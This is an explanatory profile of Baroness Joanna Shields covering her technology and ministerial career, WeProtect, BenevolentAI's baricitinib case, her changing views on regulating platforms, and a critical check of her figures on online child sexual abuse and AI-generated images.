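# Baroness Joanna Shields on AI, online harms and child safety

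## Who is Joanna Shields, and what has she done in technology and government?

Baroness Joanna Shields is an American-British technology executive and a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected upper chamber. She ran the social network Bebo, held senior posts at Google and Facebook, and was the UK's first Minister for Internet Safety and Security from 2015 to 2017. She played a leading role in founding WeProtect, an international alliance against the online sexual exploitation of children. From 2018 to 2023 she was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a London company that used artificial intelligence to look for medicines. Since then she has worked mainly on AI policy and on protecting children online.

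### Technology companies, 1989 to 2013

In a Lords debate in March 2017, Shields recalled that her first computer science class, in 1980, had three women among 400 students (Hansard, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media*, 2017). Her official biography, UK Parliament's *Baroness Shields*, begins with eight years at Electronics for Imaging, a Californian printing-technology company, followed by three years running the start-up Veon. She was vice president international at RealNetworks, an early internet audio and video company, from 2000 to 2002, then worked at the data-security firm Decru and joined Google in 2005.

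Accounts of Shields's job at Google differ slightly. UK Parliament lists her as managing director for AdSense (Google's system for placing ads on other companies' websites), syndication and partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Joanna Shields to lead Tech City Investment Organisation*, a 2012 announcement from Number 10, calls her Google's managing director for the whole region. The narrower title is safer to use.

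In 2007 she left to run Bebo, a social network that competed with MySpace and Facebook. AOL bought it the following year for $850 million in cash, according to Search Engine Land's *In Unexpected Move, AOL Buys Social Network Bebo For $850 Million*. Bebo had roughly 100 employees. eWeek's *AOL to Buy Social Network Bebo For $850M* reports that AOL's chief executive rejected a journalist's suggestion on the conference call that the price was too high. Shields stayed on to run Bebo inside AOL, and in 2010 moved to Facebook as vice president and managing director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

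These were advertising businesses, whose income depended on how much time people spent with them. Social networks now influence that time largely through recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user sees next, usually to hold their attention. Shields spent years on the commercial side of this industry before she began to criticise it. That experience gives her criticism some authority, but it also raises questions about her own part in the industry.

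### Public office, 2013 to 2018

Shields's first public job was as chief executive of the Tech City Investment Organisation, a government body that sought foreign investment for the technology firms clustered in east London. She started in January 2013. (Marketing Week's *Former Facebook exec Joanna Shields steps down as Tech City CEO* (2014) dates her leadership from October 2012, when the government announced the appointment.) She stepped down as chief executive in February 2014 but stayed as unpaid chair. That year she also became David Cameron's adviser on the digital economy.

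In September 2014 she became a life peer, a person who may sit in the House of Lords for life but cannot pass the title to an heir. She entered the House on 16 October, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Baroness Shields*. She joined the government on 13 May 2015. Silicon UK's *Government Appoints Joanna Shields As Internet Security Minister* reported that she stepped down as Tech City chair to do so.

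Shields was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest of the main ministerial grades. Ministers at this rank handle part of a department's business under its secretary of state. The job was unpaid. She started at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport and from 3 December 2015 also worked at the Home Office. The government explained in *Ministerial appointment* (2015) that she was given the second post because her brief crossed both departments, covering online abuse, exploitation and bullying as well as terrorist and extremist content. She also led work on a law to require age verification for pornography, meaning a check, often against a document or bank card, that a user is over a set age. Age verification is one form of what specialists now call age assurance, which covers all methods of establishing or estimating a user's age.

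On 16 December 2016 Theresa May's government moved Shields entirely to the Home Office and made her the Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Crime and Harms. *Baroness Shields appointed as the PM's Special Representative* (2016) described this as a shift from domestic to international work. She left ministerial office on 15 June 2017 and took another unpaid post with a similar title that September. *Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Safety* (2017) described the role as representing the UK abroad and encouraging companies to develop their own safety measures. She held it until February 2018, according to the government's biography, *Baroness Shields OBE*. Parliament lists the two representative posts as one continuous role.

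### WeProtect

WeProtect began while Shields was still at Tech City. On 22 July 2013, Prime Minister David Cameron gave a speech at the children's charity NSPCC about pornography and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM is images or video of the sexual abuse of children, and today includes realistic AI-generated material. In the speech, *The internet and pornography* (Cameron, 2013), he announced a UK-US taskforce that would lead a global alliance with the large internet companies, and said he had asked Shields to head its dealings with industry.

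The next year, Shields (2014) gave the clearest account of what she did with that request in *#WeProtect Children Online Global Summit*. She described a developers' forum in May 2014 at which engineers from 48 technology companies worked on the problems of CSAM sharing and adults approaching children online for sexual purposes. Four projects came out of it. IBM, Getty Images and others proposed a police tool that combined facial recognition with automated web searches to identify victims faster. Dell and Visa Europe worked on a system that would give a young person a risk score for an online contact. Microsoft was developing a way for young people to report and block indecent images they had taken of themselves, and Facebook presented its work on identifying victims and offenders.

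Shields spoke at the London summit that launched WeProtect internationally in December 2014. More than 50 countries, 26 technology companies and 10 non-governmental organisations took part. The government reported in *Global war declared on online child sexual abuse* that 48 countries and international organisations had signed a statement of action, committing them to build or contribute to a database of known abuse images and to set up bodies where the public could report such material. The UK also pledged £50 million over five years to a child protection fund that UNICEF would administer.

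The alliance's main product is the Model National Response, a framework that governments adopted at a second summit in Abu Dhabi in 2015. It has no legal force, but it lists the capabilities a country needs to deal with online child sexual abuse, so a government can use it to see what is missing. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Preventing and tackling child sexual exploitation and abuse* groups these capabilities under policy and legislation, criminal justice, support for victims, society and culture, industry, and research. Under industry, for example, a country should have a way for the public to report offences, and companies with the power and willingness to block and remove CSAM.

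It is hard to say how much abuse this has prevented. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Framing the Future* reviewed the framework's use in 42 countries, but its stated purpose was to illustrate what countries had done, not to assess their progress. Counts of CSAM don't show this either. Shields has cited a 64% rise between 2020 and 2021 in web addresses that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds and removes CSAM, identified as containing or leading to such material. The rise may not mean failure, because the figure depends on how hard people search. When the foundation began looking for images in 2014 instead of waiting for reports, the number it removed rose by 109% in a year.

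WeProtect later merged with the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, a joint American and EU effort that dates from 5 December 2012, two years before the London summit, according to the European Commission's *We Protect Global Alliance to End Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. By December 2016 the British government was using the joint name, WePROTECT Global Alliance. The organisation remained inside the UK government until 1 April 2020, when philanthropic foundations took over much of the funding. WeProtect Global Alliance's *WePROTECT's transition to an independent organisation* (2020) put its membership at 97 governments, 27 technology companies and 31 civil society organisations. It is now a foundation registered in the Netherlands with more than 300 members.

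Accounts of who founded WeProtect differ, including Shields's own. In her 2022 essay *Protecting tomorrow’s children in the AI digital revolution*, she wrote that she founded it in 2014, and Parliament's biography also lists her as founder. But as a minister, she told the Lords on 9 March 2017 that the alliance "was founded and funded by this Government". WeProtect Global Alliance's *Who we are* also says that the UK government established it.

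The two descriptions are partly compatible. Cameron announced the taskforce, his government paid for what followed, and Shields, at his request, brought in the companies. It seems fair to call her a founder because she organised the effort and involved industry, though she did so with a government's authority and money rather than by setting up a private charity herself. The 2022 essay mentions the merger. *About Joanna*, the biography on her website, is less precise and credits her with founding the WeProtect Global Alliance, which is partly the work of the EU and the US government.

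### BenevolentAI and the baricitinib case

Shields became chief executive of BenevolentAI in 2018. She has said its purpose is to use AI and machine learning to find new and better treatments for disease. She has also cited the company as an example of technology used well, though the best evidence for that view is a single drug.

Baricitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that pass on the signals behind inflammation. In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI used the company's knowledge graph to look for an approved drug that might help against the new coronavirus. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the protein it blocks, that protein and a process it takes part in, or that process and a disease in which it matters. *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*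 explains that BenevolentAI's graph drew on dozens of structured databases and on facts that software had extracted from scientific papers, and that algorithms estimated how reliable each link was and suggested links that researchers had not yet established.

The reasoning that led to baricitinib was roughly that one drug might act against both the virus and inflammation. A virus can enter a cell by endocytosis, in which the cell folds part of its outer membrane inwards and carries in whatever is attached. Proteins called numb-associated kinases, including AAK1, help control that process, so blocking them might keep the virus out. Baricitinib binds to AAK1. It also reduces inflammation, and an excessive inflammatory response damaged the lungs of many severely ill patients.

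Several other drugs fitted part of this description. The cancer drugs sunitinib and erlotinib also act on the numb-associated kinases, but patients would have struggled to tolerate the doses required. The researchers found three candidates with both properties: baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib. According to *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, baricitinib was the best of the three partly because patients take it once a day by mouth and its side effects are acceptable.

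The software brought together facts from separate parts of the literature within days, when speed mattered. It did not discover baricitinib's strong effect on AAK1, which *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* traces to a laboratory measurement that Sorrell and colleagues published in 2016. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*, by BenevolentAI's own scientists Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021), describes people querying the graph repeatedly and using their judgement on the results.

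Shields told this story to the Lords on 21 May 2020, after declaring her interest as chief executive. Her speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Shields debates involving the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2020). She said that the company had published its findings in the *Lancet* at the start of February and that small groups of Italian doctors were testing the drug by mid-March. She added that the drug's owner, Eli Lilly, had confirmed the hypothesis in the laboratory and had agreed by 10 April to a trial with the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. She called computing power and algorithms "tireless and unbiased super-researchers" and concluded that AI had already "proved its worth" against Covid-19.

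That was too early, because no large randomised trial of baricitinib had reported, and small trials run by doctors in an emergency are weak evidence that a drug works. "Unbiased" is also a generous description of a system built largely from published papers, since it will tend to overemphasise what those papers over-study and miss what they leave out. But Shields ended by crediting human ingenuity as well as the machine, which is closer to what Smith and colleagues describe.

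The later trials mostly bore her out on the drug itself:

- **ACTT-2**, the American trial, randomised 1,033 hospital patients. Those who took baricitinib with the antiviral remdesivir recovered in 7 days, against 8 on remdesivir alone, according to *Therapeutic implications of current Janus kinase inhibitors as anti-COVID agents*.
- **COV-BARRIER**, which Eli Lilly sponsored, had 1,525 patients and missed its main target: baricitinib did not significantly reduce the share of patients who got worse or died within 28 days, as *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* notes. Deaths taken alone did fall. After 60 days 10% of the baricitinib group had died and 15% of the placebo group, figures that *A Clinical Insight on New Discovered Molecules and Repurposed Drugs* reports.
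- **RECOVERY**, much the largest with 8,156 patients, found that baricitinib cut deaths within 28 days by 13%. *Antivirals in COVID-19*, which gives this result, also mentions smaller studies that found no significant benefit.

*The Efficacy and Safety of Janus Kinase Inhibitors for Patients With COVID-19* pooled three earlier randomised trials with 2,659 patients in total and found that the risk of death by day 28 was 36% lower with baricitinib. RECOVERY had three times as many patients and found a reduction about a third as large. The drug is still useful, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for adults in hospital with Covid-19 who need oxygen or breathing support.

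The trials also leave the AI's contribution uncertain, because they measured deaths and days to recovery and could not show which of baricitinib's two actions helped patients. The unusual part of BenevolentAI's hypothesis was that blocking AAK1 would hinder the virus. Laboratory work confirmed that the drug acts on AAK1 and its relatives, but patients may have benefited because baricitinib calms inflammation, an effect doctors knew about before any software was involved. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a critical review from 2026, treats the case as one of the clearest successes in its field but credits the AI only with speeding up the formation of a hypothesis that others then had to test.

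### What became of the company

Baricitinib belonged to Eli Lilly and was already on the market, with years of safety data. But to justify its investors' money, BenevolentAI had to invent its own drugs and take them through trials.

In April 2022 BenevolentAI began trading on the Euronext Amsterdam exchange by merging with Odyssey, a listed shell company set up to buy a private business. Tech.eu's *London’s BenevolentAI lists on Euronext Amsterdam to boost drug discovery in Europe* (2022) gave a valuation of up to €1.5 billion and called the deal the largest European merger of its kind. A year later the company's own experimental eczema treatment failed to relieve symptoms in a clinical trial. In May 2023 BenevolentAI cut jobs and narrowed its list of drug projects, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *BenevolentAI appoints former Bayer exec as CEO* (2024).

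Shields left on 21 September 2023. BenevolentAI's *Directorate Change* (2023) said she had decided to step down "to pursue other endeavours" and would remain as a strategic adviser. The company did not link her departure to the restructuring, and the closeness of the dates does not prove a connection.

Her successor, Jörg Möller, a former head of research at Bayer's drugs division, served from January to October 2024. BioCentury's *Co-founders Mulvaney, Brennan return to BenevolentAI as CEO Moeller departs* (2024) reported his departure and the return of the co-founder Kenneth Mulvany as executive chairman. In December, the company announced more job cuts and a shift towards selling its AI tools in separate modules, according to The Pharma Letter's *Major overhaul at BenevolentAI includes possible delisting* (2024). Shareholders then voted by more than 95% to merge it into a company called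 Osaka Holdings. BenevolentAI's *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025) announced that the original company ceased to exist on 12 March 2025. Osaka Holdings took the name BenevolentAI, and the shares left the exchange the next day, less than three years after they were listed.

None of this shows that Shields is wrong about AI in medicine. Most experimental drugs fail, whether people or software suggested them, and a company with a sound method can still run short of money. But the eczema trial tested the more ambitious claim that AI can produce new medicines, and BenevolentAI did not pass that test under her leadership. She can point to one narrower success, when software helped scientists find a second use for an old drug very quickly, and the drug saved lives.

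### Current roles

Shields still sits in the House of Lords. She is the founder and chief executive of Precognition, which advises governments and businesses on AI, and the executive chair of the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which works with countries in the Global South. She also chairs the OpenAge Initiative, an age-assurance project, and belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations and the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity. From 2020 to 2022, while running BenevolentAI, she was the first co-chair of the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

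## How did she want platforms regulated, and how did her view change?

As a minister, Shields defended a voluntary approach, which relies on agreements between government and companies instead of legal duties. Pornography sites were the main exception, because her party had promised a law on them. In March 2026 she voted for an amendment that would have required the government to keep under-16s off social media. She has explained little about this change, some of which may be due to her circumstances rather than her opinions.

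### Baroness Howe's bill

Baroness Howe of Idlicote, a peer with no party affiliation, introduced her fifth Online Safety Bill in the House of Lords in 2015. It was a private member's bill, not a government one, and was separate from the Online Safety Act 2023. Her bill would have required internet service providers and mobile phone operators to provide a service safe for children and to give customers information about online safety. It would also have made foreign pornography sites apply for licences.

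Peers examined the bill in detail on 11 December 2015. Replying for the government, Shields said, "We do not need to legislate here," according to Parallel Parliament.

Her main reason was that companies were already doing most of what the bill asked. The large internet providers had agreed to offer filters, software that blocks chosen categories of website. Mobile operators switched filters on by default and checked a customer's age before removing them. The UK Council for Child Internet Safety, which brought government, charities and companies together, gave everyone a place to raise problems. Shields was confident that providers would change their procedures if someone showed them a fault. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already published reports on internet safety, so she saw no need to require them by law.

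She also said a law would be out of date by the time it appeared, because "the world will have moved on". The British Standards Institution and the Digital Policy Alliance, a policy group, were still working on a technical standard for age verification. Shields wanted providers to adopt the standard once it was ready, and said their engineers would then need time to implement it.

Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer, replied that engineers would need the same amount of time under a law, but that a law would make the timetable firmer and leave fewer opportunities for delay. Lord Framlingham said the amendments aimed to make the system safer, not perfectly safe, and that anything that made it safer was worth doing now. Shields said she could not agree more, but continued to oppose the amendments. Howe said she was disappointed and warned that more children could come to harm before peers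 had another bill to consider.

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for Labour, said "We are confused" about the government's policy, as Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill [HL]* (2015) records. David Cameron had promised a law, while Shields had said there was no reluctance to act but had avoided promising one. Stevenson added that legislative time was scarce, so if ministers meant to legislate anyway, it would be ridiculous to waste the bill in front of them.

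Some of the confusion came from two separate promises. New EU rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, appeared to make the existing filters unlawful, and Cameron had promised a law to protect them. The Conservative manifesto had also promised age verification for pornography, on which the government planned to consult in the new year. Shields said ideas from Howe's bill would feed into the "legislative approach" that followed. So when she told peers they did not need to legislate, she was expecting legislation on both subjects. She objected to putting new duties on companies that were already cooperating.

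A year later, the government's lawyers had changed their minds about the EU rules. On 1 December 2016 Shields told the Lords that filters were lawful as long as customers could turn them off, because that made them a matter of consumer choice. The government would still legislate to remove any doubt, with a clause stating that providers "may offer" filters. The clause did not require them to, so the scheme stayed voluntary.

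The same speech gives the best figures on how well the scheme worked. BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, which together had 90% of the market, had kept their promise to make every customer choose whether to use filters. The record of smaller providers was mixed. Two-thirds of parents knew about filters, but only about a third used them. A law requiring the same choice would probably have made little difference at the four big companies, but it could have helped customers of the smaller ones, which had promised less.

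Shields's point about speed is somewhat persuasive against a law that names a particular technology, but much less so against one that sets an aim and leaves the details to a regulator. Parliament later took roughly the second approach in the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act sets the duties, and Ofcom publishes codes of practice on how to meet them, which it can revise as technology changes.

### Age verification for pornography

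With pornography sites, Shields did want compulsion. In the December 2016 speech she explained how the Digital Economy Bill, then going through Parliament, would work. The regulator was to be the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the body that gives films their age ratings, and it would proceed in steps:

1. The BBFC would identify commercial pornography sites that people in the UK could reach, and decide whether each had adequate age verification.
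2. It would notify the provider of any site that did not.
3. If the site still failed to comply and took payments, the BBFC would tell the payment company, which could withdraw its service.
4. As a last resort, the BBFC could order internet providers to block the site. MPs had added this power three days before Shields spoke.

Most of these businesses were outside the UK, where a British regulator would struggle to collect a fine. The scheme therefore worked through payment companies and internet providers, which were easier to reach. Blocking mattered most for free sites, since they had no card payments to lose. Shields said the industry had assured the government it would comply, so the final step should not be necessary. She accepted that no system would be completely effective.

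Parliament passed the scheme as Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017, but ministers never brought the requirement into force. Sections of an Act often take effect only when a minister signs an order, and the government repeatedly delayed the start date. In June 2019 it postponed the checks because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the details. That October it abandoned Part 3 and said it would pursue the same goal through its wider plans for online harms.

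Those plans became the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. The Act requires services that allow pornography, including social networks as well as dedicated pornography sites, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. The checks became compulsory for all these services in July 2025, more than eight years after Parliament passed the first law.

This history counts against both sides of the 2015 debate. Harris had argued that legislation would produce a firm timetable, but Parliament legislated and the timetable still collapsed, because ministers controlled the start date. While the government delayed, many pornography sites did not voluntarily introduce effective checks, so a child could still open them by clicking a button to say that he or she was an adult. Shields had left government by then and was not responsible for the final decision.

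### Police data, encryption and extremist content

Shields was more willing to bind companies by law when the police needed information. On 13 January 2015, four months before she became a minister, she spoke in favour of Part 3 of the Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill, which dealt with IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

There are too few IP addresses for every device to have its own, so phones and computers share them, and a phone's address can change as it moves between masts. Communications companies did not log which device had used which address at a given time, so police who found a suspect's IP address often could not trace it to a device. The bill allowed the government to make companies keep the missing records. Shields gave the example of a server holding CSAM. If police seized it, its log might show the addresses of the people who had viewed the images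 and when they had viewed them, and the companies' records could then lead police to their devices.

Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the police would know who had been using the device. Shields conceded that they would not always know, but said the address reduced the number of possible users. She pointed out that the bill did not cover the content of messages or lists of the websites people had visited. Much of the data came from systems that companies already ran, so she thought the duty was not too heavy.

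She said people were becoming harder to trace partly because of encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it; proxies, which hide a user's internet address; and the sharing of a single address by hundreds or thousands of devices. She also said there was a "pressing need" for further legislation so that investigators could get data from new kinds of internet service, as they had from telephone companies. She did not call for banning or weakening encryption in that speech.

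In January 2015 Shields treated rapid change in technology as a reason to update the law, but in her reply to Howe that December she treated it as a reason not to make a new one. She could defend the difference, because a duty to keep a specific kind of record is easier to define than a duty to provide a safe service, and because police cannot rely on each company's goodwill in a murder or terrorism case. Still, the two speeches show that she was not against regulating internet companies in general.

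She relied on cooperation with companies to tackle extremist content. In the January speech she said that the government had improved its work with them on removing terrorist material. She also cited Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which had concluded after the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby that companies must do more. She wanted companies to find better ways of alerting the government to terrorist activity on their services. In March 2017, as a minister, she described the work against violent extremism as a mixture of material that challenges extremist propaganda (counter-narratives), ways of disrupting extremists' activity, and strong procedures for handling complaints and removing content. She gave no figures for what this had achieved.

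That description was part of an answer about online abuse more generally. On 15 March 2017 Baroness Nye, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would issue statutory guidance (guidance backed by an Act of Parliament) for social media sites. She cited a recent case in which the BBC had asked Facebook about more than 100 images of children and Facebook had removed only 18. Facebook then asked the BBC's journalists for screenshots and reported the journalists to the police.

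Shields answered that the problem required "more than just legislation". She said that most platforms were based abroad, which raised difficult questions about jurisdiction, and that the speed of change would make any legal obligation hard to keep current. When the Liberal Democrat Baroness Brinton asked when the existing guidance would become statutory, Shields called that "one of a range of options". She also said that companies complied with the existing voluntary guidance, which is hard to reconcile with what the BBC had just found.

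Her position had softened a little since 2015. She no longer said that legislation was unnecessary, and she told peers that the government would keep the question under review and publish a Green Paper, a set of proposals for discussion, before the summer. Ministers speak for the government in these exchanges, so it is unclear how much of either answer was Shields's own view.

### What she has said since leaving government

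Shields spoke in two Lords debates in November 2017, a few months after she stopped being a minister. In the first, she said that technology was "transforming childhood and family life beyond recognition". In the second, on a committee report about children growing up with the internet, she called child safety online "a personal life mission", according to Parallel Parliament. Although she described the problem in strong terms, she was still the Prime Minister's special representative, with a brief to encourage voluntary measures.

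In October 2020 Shields argued that governments should be quick to make exceptions to laws when children's safety required them. The EU was about to extend its ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, to online messaging services. Some of those services voluntarily scanned messages for CSAM, and without an exception they would have had no clear legal basis for doing so. In *News, Events & Videos*, a list of her work on her website, Shields introduces her article on the subject with the sentence "Legislation cannot catch every use case." The EU adopted a temporary exception in 2021.

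This was close to what she had said in 2015. Companies were voluntarily doing something useful, and an ill-suited law was the obstacle. The article suggests that if she did lose faith in the voluntary approach, she either did so after 2020 or distinguished between companies that were trying to help and those that were not.

In 2022, Shields praised the bill that became the Online Safety Act, the UK's main internet safety law, while it was still in the Commons. Although she had been the UK's first internet safety minister, she seems not to have spoken on the bill when the Lords considered it from January to September 2023. Parallel Parliament's list of her speeches, which draws on Hansard, the official record, has none between 21 May 2020 and 25 July 2024. She was running BenevolentAI when the bill was in the Lords, which may explain her absence, though she has not said so.

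Since then her language about companies has become harsher. Her website's summary of a December 2024 speech to WeProtect's summit in Abu Dhabi blames algorithms that put engagement ahead of safety, and calls for action by governments and the police as well as technology companies. In November 2025 she wrote, "I have seen what happens when innovation outpaces responsibility". Another entry in the list describes warnings about AI and children that went "largely unheeded", and incentives inside companies that conflict with children's wellbeing.

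She doesn't mention the voluntary approach in any of these statements. It is reasonable to infer that she now trusts it less, because someone who thinks companies profit from harming children has little reason to rely on their goodwill. But she hasn't necessarily repudiated what she said as a minister. Howe's bill was largely about companies that connect people to the internet, which had no obvious commercial interest in showing pornography to children. Her recent criticism is of platforms and AI companies that earn money from attention. She could consistently prefer agreements with the first group and laws for the second. Her answers of March 2017 are harder to reconcile with this, since they were about social media.

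### Her votes in 2026

Shields voted five times on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill on 25 March 2026, each time "Content" (yes). Only one vote, Division 2, was about children's use of social media. It was on a motion from the Conservative peer Lord Nash, which passed by 266 votes to 141, according to UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). The debate in Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that the others concerned school uniforms, home education, school admissions and mobile phones in schools.

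Nash wanted the Lords to insist on an amendment that the Commons had rejected. Digital Policy Alert's *House of Commons rejected Lords amendment requiring mandatory social media access restrictions* (2026) explains that the amendment would have obliged the government to make services where users share content use highly effective age assurance to keep out under-16s. The Labour government offered a different amendment, which Nash called "a blank cheque". It gave ministers wide powers to act after a consultation that closed in May, but did not oblige them to use those powers.

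Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said the question was "not if we act, but how". She argued that Nash's amendment would commit ministers to particular measures before they had heard from parents and children, and that it would miss some AI chatbots and games. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026).

Shields had given peers much the same answer in December 2015, telling them that the argument was about how to act and that a consultation should come first. This time she voted against the minister who gave that answer. Lord Stevenson, who had opposed her in 2015, was one of only five Labour peers who voted with her. Lord Harris, who had argued for firm timetables in 2015, supported the government.

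The vote is good evidence that she was willing to back a legal restriction, but weaker evidence that she had changed her mind. All 161 Conservatives who voted took the same side, so she was also following her party. She has a professional interest in the subject too, as chair of the OpenAge Initiative, whose AgeKey credential is meant for age checks of this kind. UK Parliament records no vote by her when the Lords first voted on the amendment, on 21 January 2026, which Nash won by 261 to 150, or when the question came back to the Lords on 20, 27 and 28 April. The Lords does not record deliberate abstentions, so she may have had doubts or simply been busy.

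The dispute ended on 28 April, when peers accepted the Commons' final amendments. These went further than the government's March offer by requiring the Secretary of State to use the new power to restrict under-16s' access to social media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Lords agree amendment requiring under-16 social media restrictions* (2026).

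## What does she say AI does to children, and does the evidence support her?

Shields names four main harms: recommendation algorithms that feed children dangerous material, AI-generated CSAM and faked sexual images of real children, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and emotional dependence on chatbots. There is good evidence that sexual harm online is widespread, although several of her figures don't measure what she says they measure. There is still little research on children and chatbots, and researchers disagree about whether social media damages children's mental health.

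### How her warnings developed

In a November 2025 essay, Shields wrote that she had warned "for more than a decade" about AI creeping into the products children use. But her speeches as a minister were mainly about pornography, abuse images and extremism. Her first detailed warning about AI and children seems to be her 2022 essay for WeProtect.

In that essay Shields worried about virtual reality, where the BBC had found adults simulating sex with children present. She also worried about schools monitoring their pupils. Some American high schools were using AI surveillance, and a Chinese primary school had tried a headset that read pupils' brainwaves to check that they were paying attention. She wanted laws to protect children's "neurorights" (rights over their own brain activity) before companies or child abusers could exploit such devices. She did not mention chatbots or deepfakes, but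 image generators and ChatGPT became widely available only later that year.

Shields raised all four harms in her keynote to WeProtect's summit in December 2024. In *WeProtect Global Alliance Abu Dhabi Summit*, Shields (2024) argued that if a child shows interest in self-harm or eating disorders, recommendation algorithms show the child more content about them because it holds the child's attention. She described criminal networks that trick children into sharing explicit images and then blackmail them. She also told the story of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

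Shields was blunter about companies in the full speech than in the summary on her website. "Voluntary efforts by platforms have failed to protect young users," she said, leaving governments "no choice but to act". This is much clearer evidence than her 2026 vote that she had changed her mind since 2015.

*Protect Us*, a short film she executive-produced, premiered in Munich the next month and focuses on sexual exploitation. WeProtect Global Alliance's *New film exposes AI’s role in online child sexual exploitation* (2025) quotes her warning that predators use generative AI to make fake explicit images and to groom children. In the November 2025 essay she gave more attention to AI companions "engineered to simulate intimacy" and the business incentives behind them.

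### The keynote's figures

Shields opened the keynote by saying that about 570 children would become victims of online sexual exploitation during her address, 822,000 by the end of the day, and more than 300 million over a year. The daily and yearly figures agree, since 300 million divided by 365 is about 822,000. But 822,000 a day is about 570 a minute, so she understated the number for her address by using the figure for one minute. At her source's rate, the number for a ten-minute speech would be about 5,700.

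The 300 million figure comes from Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, whose *Executive Summary* describes it as the number of children affected by online sexual exploitation and abuse in the previous 12 months. Its researchers searched in six languages for surveys of the general population and pooled the results. The team later published its analysis in a *Lancet* journal as *Prevalence estimates and nature of online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (Fry, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 123 studies from 57 countries. They estimated that 12.5% of children had experienced online solicitation in the past year, and that 12.6% had experienced the taking or sharing of sexual images without consent, or unwanted exposure to them. Each rate is about one in eight, or about 300 million of the world's roughly 2.4 billion children.

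These categories are broad. Solicitation includes unwanted sexual questions from other teenagers, and the image category includes unwanted exposure to pornography. Fry and colleagues use "online sexual exploitation", the phrase in Shields's speech, more narrowly to mean sexual acts or images that a child exchanges for money, gifts or other needs. They estimate its prevalence at 4.7%, and that of sexual extortion at 3.5%.

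Their estimate for all types of abuse together is 8.1%, or about 194 million children. A true total could not be lower than the one in eight estimated for a single type, but this figure comes from only the 15 studies, mainly from South-East Asia and eastern Africa, that measured enough types to produce an overall estimate. The margin of error is 4.9% to 13%, or roughly 120 million to 310 million children. So 300 million is possible but near the top of the range, and the surveys disagree so much that no single number deserves much confidence. Childlight's *Into the Light Index 2026* (2026) repeats the 300 million, but reports that fewer than a quarter of the 103 countries and territories it examined have representative surveys covering abuse both online and offline.

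The bigger problem for Shields's argument is that the surveys were carried out between 2006 and 2021, before generative AI was in wide use. The estimate shows that online sexual abuse was already very common, but not how much AI has added. It also counts all children affected at some point in a year, including those whose abuse began earlier, rather than only new victims.

Shields also said that 92% of the abuse images in the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s 2023 report were "self-generated", a term for images that children take of themselves, often because someone has groomed or blackmailed them. The 92% is actually a share of webpages. IWF's *'Self-generated' child sexual abuse* reports that 254,071 of the 275,652 pages the IWF acted on contained such material, and explains that analysts tag a page if any image on it qualifies. One page may hold thousands of images, so the share of images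 could be very different. The headline of IWF's *More than 90% of child sexual abuse images on internet are 'self-generated'* (2024) contains the same mistake. The figure also isn't evidence about AI, because the IWF classes AI-generated images as "not self-generated".

She was more accurate about deepfakes among schoolchildren. She said that a tenth of 9- to 17-year-olds knew someone their own age who had used AI to make explicit images of other people. The figure comes from a survey of 1,040 minors in the United States by Thorn (2024), an American charity that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who created deepfake nudes* (2024), 11% said yes, about 80% said no and 10% declined to answer. Shields didn't mention that the survey covered only the United States. The figure also doesn't measure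 how many children make such images or appear in them, since a whole class may know about one case.

### AI-generated images and the law

Newer figures support her warning that AI-generated CSAM would grow. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Videos have increased faster. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, a rise of 26,362%, which implies only 13 the year before. Many showed real, recognisable children. Like earlier IWF figures, these totals depend partly on where analysts look, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 3,440.

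Children's own reports also point to a growing problem. Report Remove is a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves removed. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these include ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Sextortion reports to the service had also passed the 2025 total by October, and 95% involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026). Sextortion does not require AI, and Shields's description of it in the keynote involved real images.

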